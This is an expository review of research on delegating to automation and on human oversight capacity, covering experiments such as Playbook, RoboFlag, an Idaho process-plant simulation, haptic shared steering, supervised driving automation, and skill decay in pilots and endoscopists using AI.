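Christopher Miller, who helped develop the idea of delegation, explains it using the example of a business trip. A traveller can ask an assistant to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, or can specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The assistant has more autonomy if the request is less specific, if they can book without asking for approval, or if they can spend $5,000 instead of $100. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) describes delegation as setting how broad the task is, how much authority the subordinate has, and which resources they may use.

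Miller's levels of authority run from full, where the subordinate doesn't have to report back, down to none. At one level in between, the subordinate goes ahead unless the supervisor overrides the plan. Miller warns that having the right to override doesn't guarantee that a person can do so in time or without making the system unstable. He leaves the problem to the supervisor, who "might need some assistance".

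The best-known delegation interface is Playbook, named after a sports team's book of plays. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator picks a play such as "airfield denial" and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software works out the rest or reports that it can't, for instance because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target. An operator in a hurry could produce a complete plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the software, could specify the formation and limit the altitude at take-off.

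### Workload, competence and unpredictability

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a trade-off that they credit to Miller and Parasuraman (2007): letting operators decide what to automate adds to their workload, while letting the machine decide makes the system less predictable.

The machine's competence also matters, because a supervisor can hand over more work to a more capable subordinate. Miller adds that the supervisor's workload falls further when the subordinate also has more authority.

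Suppose a team of robots has to search ten buildings. An operator who chooses which robot searches each room has a heavy workload. If the robots divide up the rooms themselves, the operator has less to do but can't tell where each robot will go next. The operator could avoid both problems by asking the team to search only five buildings, but then the team achieves less. A better interface can reduce all three problems, but a designer still has to decide how to balance them.

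Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, designed a delegation interface for an operator who uses two ground robots and a helicopter to clear a road of bombs. They thought that when automation changes without the user's knowledge or approval, its unpredictability could outweigh its benefits. They also thought their own approach might add to the operator's workload and make switching between tasks slow.

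Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that people usually can't save mental effort by delegating if they have to know everything the automation is doing and why. Operators who delegate to reduce their workload therefore also accept some ignorance, which may not matter until the automation fails.

### Calling plays for four robots or eight

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first of three experiments, the interface helped participants win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could both call plays and steer robots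 by hand, although their workload rose slightly.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa, who took part in the research, describes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. Some let participants only send robots to a point on the map. Others offered plays, such as patrolling the border, or "superplays" that set a strategy for a group. Four of the interfaces also let participants choose how many robots an order applied to, and the most flexible of these let them choose the kind of order too.

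People performed better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but with eight that benefit disappeared and workload was significantly higher. A trade-off would produce this result if choosing among so many options used attention that people also needed for managing eight robots.

Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator, running it 1,000 times for each interface. The modelled workload broadly matched people's ratings. But Furukawa had assumed that more options make decisions slower, and that operators would generally have to intervene twice as often with eight robots as with four. The model shows that these assumptions could produce the observed pattern, but it isn't independent evidence that they are true. The model also fitted two of the interfaces poorly until Furukawa changed an assumption about how often operators had to intervene.

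RoboFlag shows that people can use delegation to respond to an unpredictable opponent. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, which works on nuclear energy for the US government, tested control differently in their experiments, by including a machine that stops working properly without an obvious sign.

### An imaginary chemical plant

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) asked how much to automate in new kinds of nuclear reactor. Earlier research had suggested that adaptable automation could perform almost as well as full automation without impairing the operator, but few studies had compared it with automation fixed at an intermediate level.

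Reactor operators are scarce, so the researchers invented a chemical plant that other people could learn to run. Water passed through a heater tank and a storage tank into two mixing tanks, where pumps added a fictional chemical called Pantheradine. Each mixing tank supplied one customer. The operator had to keep seven quantities within range: the levels in the four tanks, the temperature in the heater tank, and the concentration in each mixing tank.

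The plant had four modes:

- In *manual* mode, the operator controlled every pump and valve and the heater.
- In *intermediate* mode, the software also monitored the plant. When a quantity was heading out of range, it proposed a remedy and estimated how much time was left. The operator could confirm the remedy, which the software then carried out, or disregard it.
- In *adaptable* mode, the operator could switch each tank between manual and automatic control. A tank could be automatic only if the tanks before it in the process were automatic too.
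- In *automatic* mode, the software ran everything, but the operator could put any pump or valve back under manual control.

In the first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent an hour on the task, and the intermediate and adaptable modes gave similar results. The researchers doubted that the comparison was fair, because the students had little training and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. The students also delegated about the same number of actions in both modes, so the modes may have been too alike in practice.

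For the second experiment, the researchers simplified the screen, improved the training and recruited 16 of the laboratory's employees for about 10 hours each. Four had operated a process before. Before going further, everyone had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then returned for four sessions, each with a 20-minute run in every mode.

Every run included two routine changes and two faults. In a routine change, a customer asked for a different concentration or flow rate, and the operator had about a minute to adjust the plant. The faults affected the pumps that supplied the chemical. Sometimes the automation failed and the operator had to override it. Other times a pump gradually delivered less without any explicit warning, and if it was under automatic control, the operator had to notice the problem, switch it to manual and set a new flow. Each operator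 faced eight faults in each mode.

### What each mode gained and lost

The main measure was how many seconds in a minute at least one quantity was out of range, so lower numbers are better.

| Average seconds out of range | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute before a routine change | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minute during the change | 10.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
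| Minute after the change | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Minute after a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

The ranking of the modes in routine minutes reversed completely after a fault, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In manual mode, performance in the minute after a fault was no worse than in the ordinary minute before a routine change. This comparison makes manual mode look slightly too good, because the researchers started a fault only when everything was in range. Still, people who were constantly adjusting pumps seem to have handled a failing pump as one more adjustment. In automatic mode, the same kinds of fault took the plant from almost perfect control to nearly 17 seconds out of range.

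The two middle modes are easier to compare if manual control counts as 0% and automatic control as 100%. The share of the routine benefit that a mode captured is

benefit share = (manual − mode) / (manual − automatic)

and the share of the failure cost that came with it is

cost share = (mode − manual) / (automatic − manual)

For the adaptable mode during a routine change, the benefit share is (10.6 − 6.4) / (10.6 − 4.3) = 4.2 / 6.3, or about 67%, and the cost share is (11.9 − 5.8) / (16.7 − 5.8) = 6.1 / 10.9, or about 56%.

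| | Intermediate | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit share, minute before a change | 72% | 89% |
| Benefit share, minute during the change | 40% | 67% |
| Benefit share, minute after the change | 19% | 83% |
| Cost share, minute after a fault | 11% | 56% |

Alternating equally between manual and automatic runs would give 50% of the benefit and 50% of the drawback. A mode is therefore better than alternating only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the drawback. Both middle modes meet this condition on all three routine measures, but which looks better depends on the minute chosen. During the change, the intermediate mode's benefit share exceeds its drawback share by 29 points, and the adaptable mode's by only 11. In the minute afterwards, the margin is 27 points for the adaptable mode and 8 for the intermediate mode.

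The choice of mode also depends on how often faults occur. Compared with the intermediate mode, the adaptable mode saved 1.7 seconds during each routine change and lost 4.9 seconds after each fault. On these figures alone, it saves time overall if routine changes are at least about three times as common as faults, which they probably are in any well-run plant. But time lost after a fault matters more, because a few seconds of an unnoticed fault might lead to an accident, while a slow routine change only makes the product slightly weak for a few seconds. For every hundred faults, there were about six safety shutdowns in the manual and intermediate modes, 11 in the adaptable mode and 13 in the automatic mode.

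### Full authority and a slower recovery

In the adaptable mode, people could automate the whole plant, run all of it by hand or take back what they had delegated at any time. After a fault, however, the plant was out of range for twice as long as in manual mode. People's capacity to intervene fell despite their full authority over delegation. Le Blanc and colleagues had expected the adaptable mode to beat the intermediate one after a fault, but it did worse.

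How much people delegated could explain the result. Suppose they had automated the tank with the failing pump 56% of the time, did as badly then as in automatic mode, and otherwise did as well as in manual mode. The average would be

0.56 × 16.7 + 0.44 × 5.8 ≈ 11.9 seconds

which is what the researchers found. On this account, having the choice did nothing in itself. People used it to reduce their involvement, and some of their capacity to intervene went with it. If they had in fact automated that tank 80% of the time, having the choice would have protected them to some extent, and if they had automated it 30% of the time, it would have made things worse. The software recorded the setting of every pump about every five seconds, but Le Blanc and colleagues give no figures on delegation in the second experiment.

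The intermediate mode fits a simple trade-off less easily. It provided a good part of the routine benefit, at least before and during a change, and people recovered from faults almost as fast as by hand. Approving each remedy may have kept them involved with every tank. But the prompts also showed which quantity was likely to go out of range soonest and how long that would take, so they could have directed people to the right tank after a pump fault. If the information made the difference, a designer could add the same warnings to the adaptable mode and perhaps recover part of the loss. The experiment changed the operator's role and the available information together, so it can't show which mattered.

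Unpredictability may also have contributed. The participants had learned to find a steady speed for each pump, whereas the software kept starting and stopping pumps and let the concentrations swing within the permitted range. In the questionnaires, people rated the automatic mode as the most variable of the four. A slowly failing pump is probably harder to spot when the concentration is rising and falling anyway. Switching a pump to manual before adjusting it also took a couple of extra clicks, but those can't account for much of an 11-second gap.

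Choosing what to delegate didn't feel like a burden to the Idaho participants. They rated the adaptable mode as less demanding than the intermediate and manual modes, and only the automatic mode as easier. A tank stayed automatic until they changed it, so they didn't have to keep renewing the automation as Bailey's students did. They rated the adaptable mode as the most stable and the least complex, and said it left them the most spare mental capacity, even though they recovered from faults more slowly with it than with the intermediate mode.

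*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* found a similar gap between what people want and what helps them. Participants picked out brief lines on a screen and brief tones in their earphones, helped by software that was right 90% of the time. They did better when the researchers assigned the level of automation than when participants could choose it, but the comparison is weakened because it spans separate experiments. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information the automation gave about itself. The operators used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed setting.

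Giving operators authority can still be worthwhile, since the Army pilots understood more when they could refuse a handoff. But the pilots' automation was rarely on, whereas the Idaho operators could hand over the entire plant for as long as they wanted. Authority may help people keep track of changes in the automation but do little for them once they have left a task to the machine for a long time.

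### How far to trust the figures

The Idaho results are averages without significance tests or margins of error, which is a serious weakness because the participants differed so much. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst averaged 35. Comparing two modes with 16 people would reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The 1.2-second difference between the manual and intermediate modes could easily be noise, so the intermediate mode's true share of the added time out of range might be zero or several times 11%. The steady rise across all four modes is stronger evidence than the difference between any two adjacent modes.

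The shutdown figures are even less reliable. One person had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, roughly half of all shutdowns that followed a fault, while eight of the 16 people had one or none.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about situation awareness, because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. The researchers froze the simulation three times in each run and asked which quantities were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. On the first question, the average score was 6.92 out of 7, and people did slightly worse in manual mode, probably because more quantities were out of range and so there was more to report. On the second, the averages ranged from 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode to 5.73 in automatic mode. Le Blanc and colleagues read this as the usual decline in awareness, but a difference of 0.08 points so near the maximum is very weak evidence. People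 may have recovered slowly because they had lost track of the plant's state, or because they knew it but were slow to work out what to do.

Practice cut the average time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, a bigger change than the difference between the manual and adaptable modes. Experienced operators might therefore lose less when they delegate. But these participants met a fault about every ten minutes, so they were probably more alert to the next one than operators at work would be.

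Le Blanc and colleagues recommended further experiments with working control-room operators in a full-scale simulator. The first would compare the manual, intermediate and automatic modes, but not the adaptable one.

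## Steering together with the machine: evidence from driving

At any moment, each pump in the Idaho plant was under either manual or automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank called this *trading* control. In *sharing* control, a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, apply the distinction to cars. A driver trades control with adaptive cruise control, which handles the speed while the driver watches, and shares control with a steering wheel that nudges the car towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers.

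Shared steering is the most direct attempt to combine high human control with high automation, because the driver and the machine can steer at the same time.

### How a driver and a motor share a steering wheel

In *haptic shared control*, a motor adds torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel. The driver feels this torque and can follow or overpower it. The steering wheel stays coupled to the front wheels, so the combined torque from the driver and motor steers the car. Control can shift between them without the driver pressing a button. As Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Who's the Boss*, the driver takes control by tensing muscles and yields it by relaxing them.

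One such system predicts where the car will be in one second if the steering wheel stays still. It then calculates a torque, in newton metres, from the predicted distance to the lane centre (in metres) and the predicted angle between car and lane (in degrees):

torque = strength × (0.08 × distance + 0.9 × angle)

The strength is 2 in the normal version and 4 in a strong one. If the car is about to be half a metre off centre and pointing half a degree away from the lane, the normal version applies 2 × (0.04 + 0.45) = 0.98 newton metres. People steering without help in the same simulator applied 0.64 newton metres on average, so a driver who wants to steer differently can overpower the system.

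De Winter and colleagues disagree about shared control. One of the three thinks it can remedy the usual problems of automation, while another thinks trading control is the better way to make roads safer. All three agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. Supporters of sharing say its purpose is more to keep drivers ready to catch the machine's errors than to improve their steering, a claim that can be tested only when the machine fails.

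### Switching off the support before a curve

In one simulator experiment, 32 people drove along an empty single-lane road at a fixed 100 km/h. Each drove for about seven minutes without support and about seven minutes with each of four kinds of support. Two were the normal and strong versions described above, which applied torque continuously. The other two applied torque only when the car was about to be more than half a metre from the lane centre. One of these stopped once the car was back within that limit, and the other guided it back to within 10 centimetres of the centre.

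The researchers switched off the support without warning near the end of each drive, about 1.5 seconds before a right-hand curve. They compared steering in that curve with steering in a matching curve earlier in the drive.

| | No support | Beyond 0.5 m only | Beyond 0.5 m, then back to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre before the switch-off (m) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
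| Largest distance in the earlier curve (m) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Largest distance in the curve after the switch-off (m) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |

With normal continuous support, drivers stayed 0.11 metres closer to the centre in the earlier curve than they did unaided, but strayed 0.11 metres further from it after the support was switched off. With strong support, they stayed 0.18 metres closer and then strayed 0.22 metres further. The improvement was statistically significant at both levels of support, but the later loss was significant only with strong support. The pattern resembles the lumberjack effect, even though the drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout.

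Drivers who had pushed harder against the continuous torque strayed further towards the inside of the curve in the first three seconds after it stopped, probably because they were still countering it. This cause seems to differ from the passivity that Endsley and Kiris suspected, since these drivers were fully involved but had adjusted their steering to the machine's.

Other drivers nearly let go of the wheel. With strong support, a car with nobody holding the wheel would have averaged 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than drivers managed without support. Shared control can therefore become supervision if the machine steers well enough.

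After the strong support vanished, drivers came closer to leaving the lane than unaided drivers did in the same final curve. At the closest point, they were on average 3.7 seconds from crossing a line, compared with 5.2 seconds for unaided drivers. The researchers still thought the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous support, where the lowest figure earlier on was 2.4 seconds. But that figure is the lowest in more than six minutes of driving, which gives far more opportunity for a bad moment than the 14 seconds or so behind the 3.7-second figure. The loss of safety margin was brief, and the average driver stayed in the lane.

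The two systems that didn't intervene near the centre had no measurable after-effect. They also reduced the largest error over the whole drive from 0.77 metres to 0.60 and 0.55. This looks like the combination that should be possible under the two-dimensional view, but the first system's conditions for acting were met only 2.8% of the time, so it added little autonomy. Most drivers also couldn't tell that these systems had stopped working, whereas they usually noticed when continuous support disappeared.

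When the machine's steering force disappears, the driver can easily cope because the road is still visible and their hands are already on the wheel. Obstacles are harder, because the driver needs to know how the machine will steer in the next few seconds. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, point out that drivers can feel from the torque how the machine is steering now, but not what it will do next.

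### Eyes on the obstacle and hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees in a car that, almost without fault, steered itself and followed another car around a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved around either a filled garbage bag or a stationary balloon car, revealing the obstacle about three seconds ahead.

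The first 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise a car that braked by itself, and they got no reminders. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Their instructions made them responsible for supervising the car and intervening, and they got a warning if they looked away too much. Sixty also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

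| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders kept these drivers' eyes on the road 93% of the time between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle they were looking at. They were responsible for the car and had full authority to override it, and some were already holding the wheel, but they lacked the capacity to intervene when they needed it.

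Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. Many drivers saw the obstacle but assumed that the car would deal with it, despite their training. One had almost started to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". These drivers seem to have been swayed more by half an hour of flawless driving than by the training. Experiencing an earlier fault didn't solve the problem either. In the group of 16, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle, and six drivers had done nothing about it.

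Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The obstacle had come into view briefly about 11 seconds ahead, before the other car hid it again. Drivers who later reported high trust in the car and those who reported low trust both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked and about half never steered.

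Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers normally act when an object grows in their view faster than they expect. A driver who expects the car to brake late will accept more of this growth before acting. By the time the driver realizes that the car won't brake, there may be no room left to avoid the object.

The evidence on trust needs some caution because the drivers gave their ratings after the event. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, but someone who has just steered around a bag because the car did nothing has good reason to report low trust. Inattention may also have contributed, since 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

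The test track may also have inflated the crash rate. The garbage bag and the balloon were soft, a test leader and a backup driver sat in the car, and two of the five drivers who crashed in the group of 16 said they had actively decided not to intervene. The experiment also cannot rule out a benefit from holding the wheel. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with the hands-on rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction in the crash rate of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 29.

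Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove manually, so some drivers might have hit the obstacle even without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares manual driving with Level 2 (partial) automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. With the automation on, drivers responded later to hazards and came closer to a collision than in manual driving, but they were not consistently slower to first look at the hazards. This fits the explanation that drivers see the danger in time and wait for the car to act.

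### Partial automation on ordinary roads

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared partial automation with manual driving. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| With partial automation | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
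| More looking away from the road and traffic | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| More engagement in other activities | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| The same, on real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The finding about glances is the best supported. It held in simulators and on roads, and also when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, some of which are part of supervising the car. They found no sign of publication bias in this result. The evidence for an increase in other activities came mainly from three simulator samples and showed signs of publication bias.

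Drivers looked away more even though their workload hadn't changed. Vasta and Biondi's explanation is that supervising is dull, so drivers look at other things until they are as busy as before. If so, software that adjusts the automation to the driver's workload, like the adaptive systems tested on pilots, might not detect that the driver was paying less attention to the road.

In most of these studies, people drove for less than two hours. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, followed drivers for longer. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, once drivers had spent a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, their odds of seeming disengaged had more than doubled since the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

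Expert drivers may supervise automation differently. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car that appeared to drive itself and simulated a Level 3 system. From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that drivers needed continuous awareness of the situation to trust the car and act, although a Level 3 system is meant to let them stop watching the road until it signals them to take over. The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether such awareness would have improved their takeovers.

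### Cars that let the driver help

In the study by Victor and colleagues, the car steered while drivers held the wheel. Supporters of shared control could reasonably reply that the drivers would have expected less of the car if they had had to help steer all along. Some production cars allow a limited form of shared steering. When a driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, the Ford and Nissan systems stay on, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stop centring the car.

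Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied whether letting drivers steer jointly with the automation affects their willingness to steer. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), they showed videos of highway driving to 1,260 owners of cars that do or don't allow joint steering. When the car in the video was about to pass a pickup with a weaving trailer, owners of cars that allow joint steering were 48% less likely than the other owners to expect to keep driving hands-free.

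Most owners of both kinds of system believed that theirs stayed on when they steered, so the difference probably came more from habit than from knowledge of the design. Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. But these are answers to an online survey, and the drivers who crashed on the test track might also have said beforehand that they would steer. Ford buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers.

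A system that switches off when the driver steers can also conflict with its safety checks. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said it was hard to turn the wheel to show that their hands were on it without accidentally switching off Tesla's Autopilot.

Regulators have relied on similar checks. European rules, as Pipkorn and colleagues described them in 2021, required a car to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30. In Victor and colleagues' study, seven of the nine drivers who crashed under a hands-on rule were holding the wheel 15 seconds before they hit the obstacle.

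## Skill decay in pilots, doctors and programmers

The drivers who hit the garbage bag knew how to steer around one, but they lost their capacity to intervene for a few seconds, mostly because they expected the car to act. Automation could also weaken that capacity more slowly. People may lose a skill after months or years without practice, which is called *skill decay*, or never learn it because a machine did the work when they were supposed to be learning.

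A clear display can help a pilot who has lost track of the altitude. It helps much less if the pilot has forgotten how to check one altimeter against another, and hardly at all if the pilot never learned. If automation causes people to lose skills over time or never learn them, good displays and override buttons won't be enough to keep human control high as autonomy rises.

Most automation experiments last a few hours, so they can measure only the first kind of loss. None of the 35 studies of adaptive automation that Johnson pooled measured long-term retention, but two tested people on the manual task after the automation was removed. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

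### Airline pilots without their computers

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots largely kept their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, got significantly worse.

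Airline pilots fly often, but software does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out tasks on request, but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

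The pilots followed a programmed route with the autopilot, by hand with a *flight director* (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and by hand using only the basic instruments. All 16 had practised flying on basic instruments during their early training, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. On the arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% on basic instruments. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their assigned altitudes, respectively, by more than 300 feet. None of these differences was statistically significant.

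The pilots had more trouble during a missed approach, in which they break off the landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The results table seems to list the 12 misses under flights without the flight director, but the text reports the opposite. Casner and colleagues call the pilots' hand-eye skills "mostly intact", which is fair for the calmer parts of the flight but overstates how well they flew the missed approach.

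In the navigation test, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next. All of them had practised this during their early training, but none still did it without the computer's route to refer to.

| Task without the flight management computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
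| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The others could mostly still work the beacon equipment, but they made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart and working out what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

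The researchers also disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures and introduced three such failures. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it in time. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots worked out the problem, yet 15 also flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Half of the pilots set it off between four and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

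These results show that the pilots' skills were weak, but not that they had decayed. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures, since three of the 16 didn't recall getting much training in it, even at the start of their careers.

The pilots' reports of their own thoughts are better evidence that automation played a part. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (*r* = .56), and mind-wandering accounted for about 31% of the variation in errors.

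Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work, and lose them if they think about other things. But the study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation between mind-wandering and errors could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Tired or less able pilots might also let their minds wander and make more errors, regardless of how years of automation had affected their skills.

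It is also not settled that hand-flying skills survive. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach using basic instruments, and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both studies could be right, because a pilot's control could become noticeably rougher without the aircraft straying 300 feet from its assigned altitude.

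### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the same experts before and after automation was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

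The study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, over roughly three months before the change and three months after it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

| Colonoscopies | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the AI, unaided | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
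| After the AI, unaided | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After the AI, with its help | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers also calculated an odds ratio, which allows for differences between patients:

odds ratio = odds of finding an adenoma after the AI / odds before it

A ratio of 1 means no change. The result was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

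The fall is probably not due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have left doctors rushed or tired. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped test this.

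The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjustment accounts for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The largest fall, 12 percentage points, came at the centre that had started with the highest detection rate. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

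The doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI's help than they had before they started using it, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. If the software helps at all, something else was lowering detection. That could be a loss of skill, but the heavier schedule or the new patients would have had the same effect.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials that compared aided with unaided colonoscopies by the same doctors would exaggerate the software's benefit. A large study of American veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem because its comparison group worked at 97 other facilities. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the software still raised detection in that study. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to come only from comparison with doctors whose skills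 had declined, though the study doesn't show how the doctors who used the software would do without it.

Even if the AI did cause the Polish decline, three months is a short time for experts with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. That would be a change of habit, closer to drivers waiting for the car to act than to a pilot forgetting a procedure. It would still harm patients, but a doctor could presumably correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

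### Norway and Japan found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

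| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group got significantly worse. This study was better designed to detect skill decay, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and the AI period lasted months. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also doesn't differ clearly from the Polish result, since a rough comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about .07.

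Another difference is that the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, while the Polish one includes adenomas of any size. In Poland, the number of *advanced* adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063. If AI makes doctors more likely to overlook small and early growths but not advanced ones, Pedersen and colleagues could have missed much of the effect.

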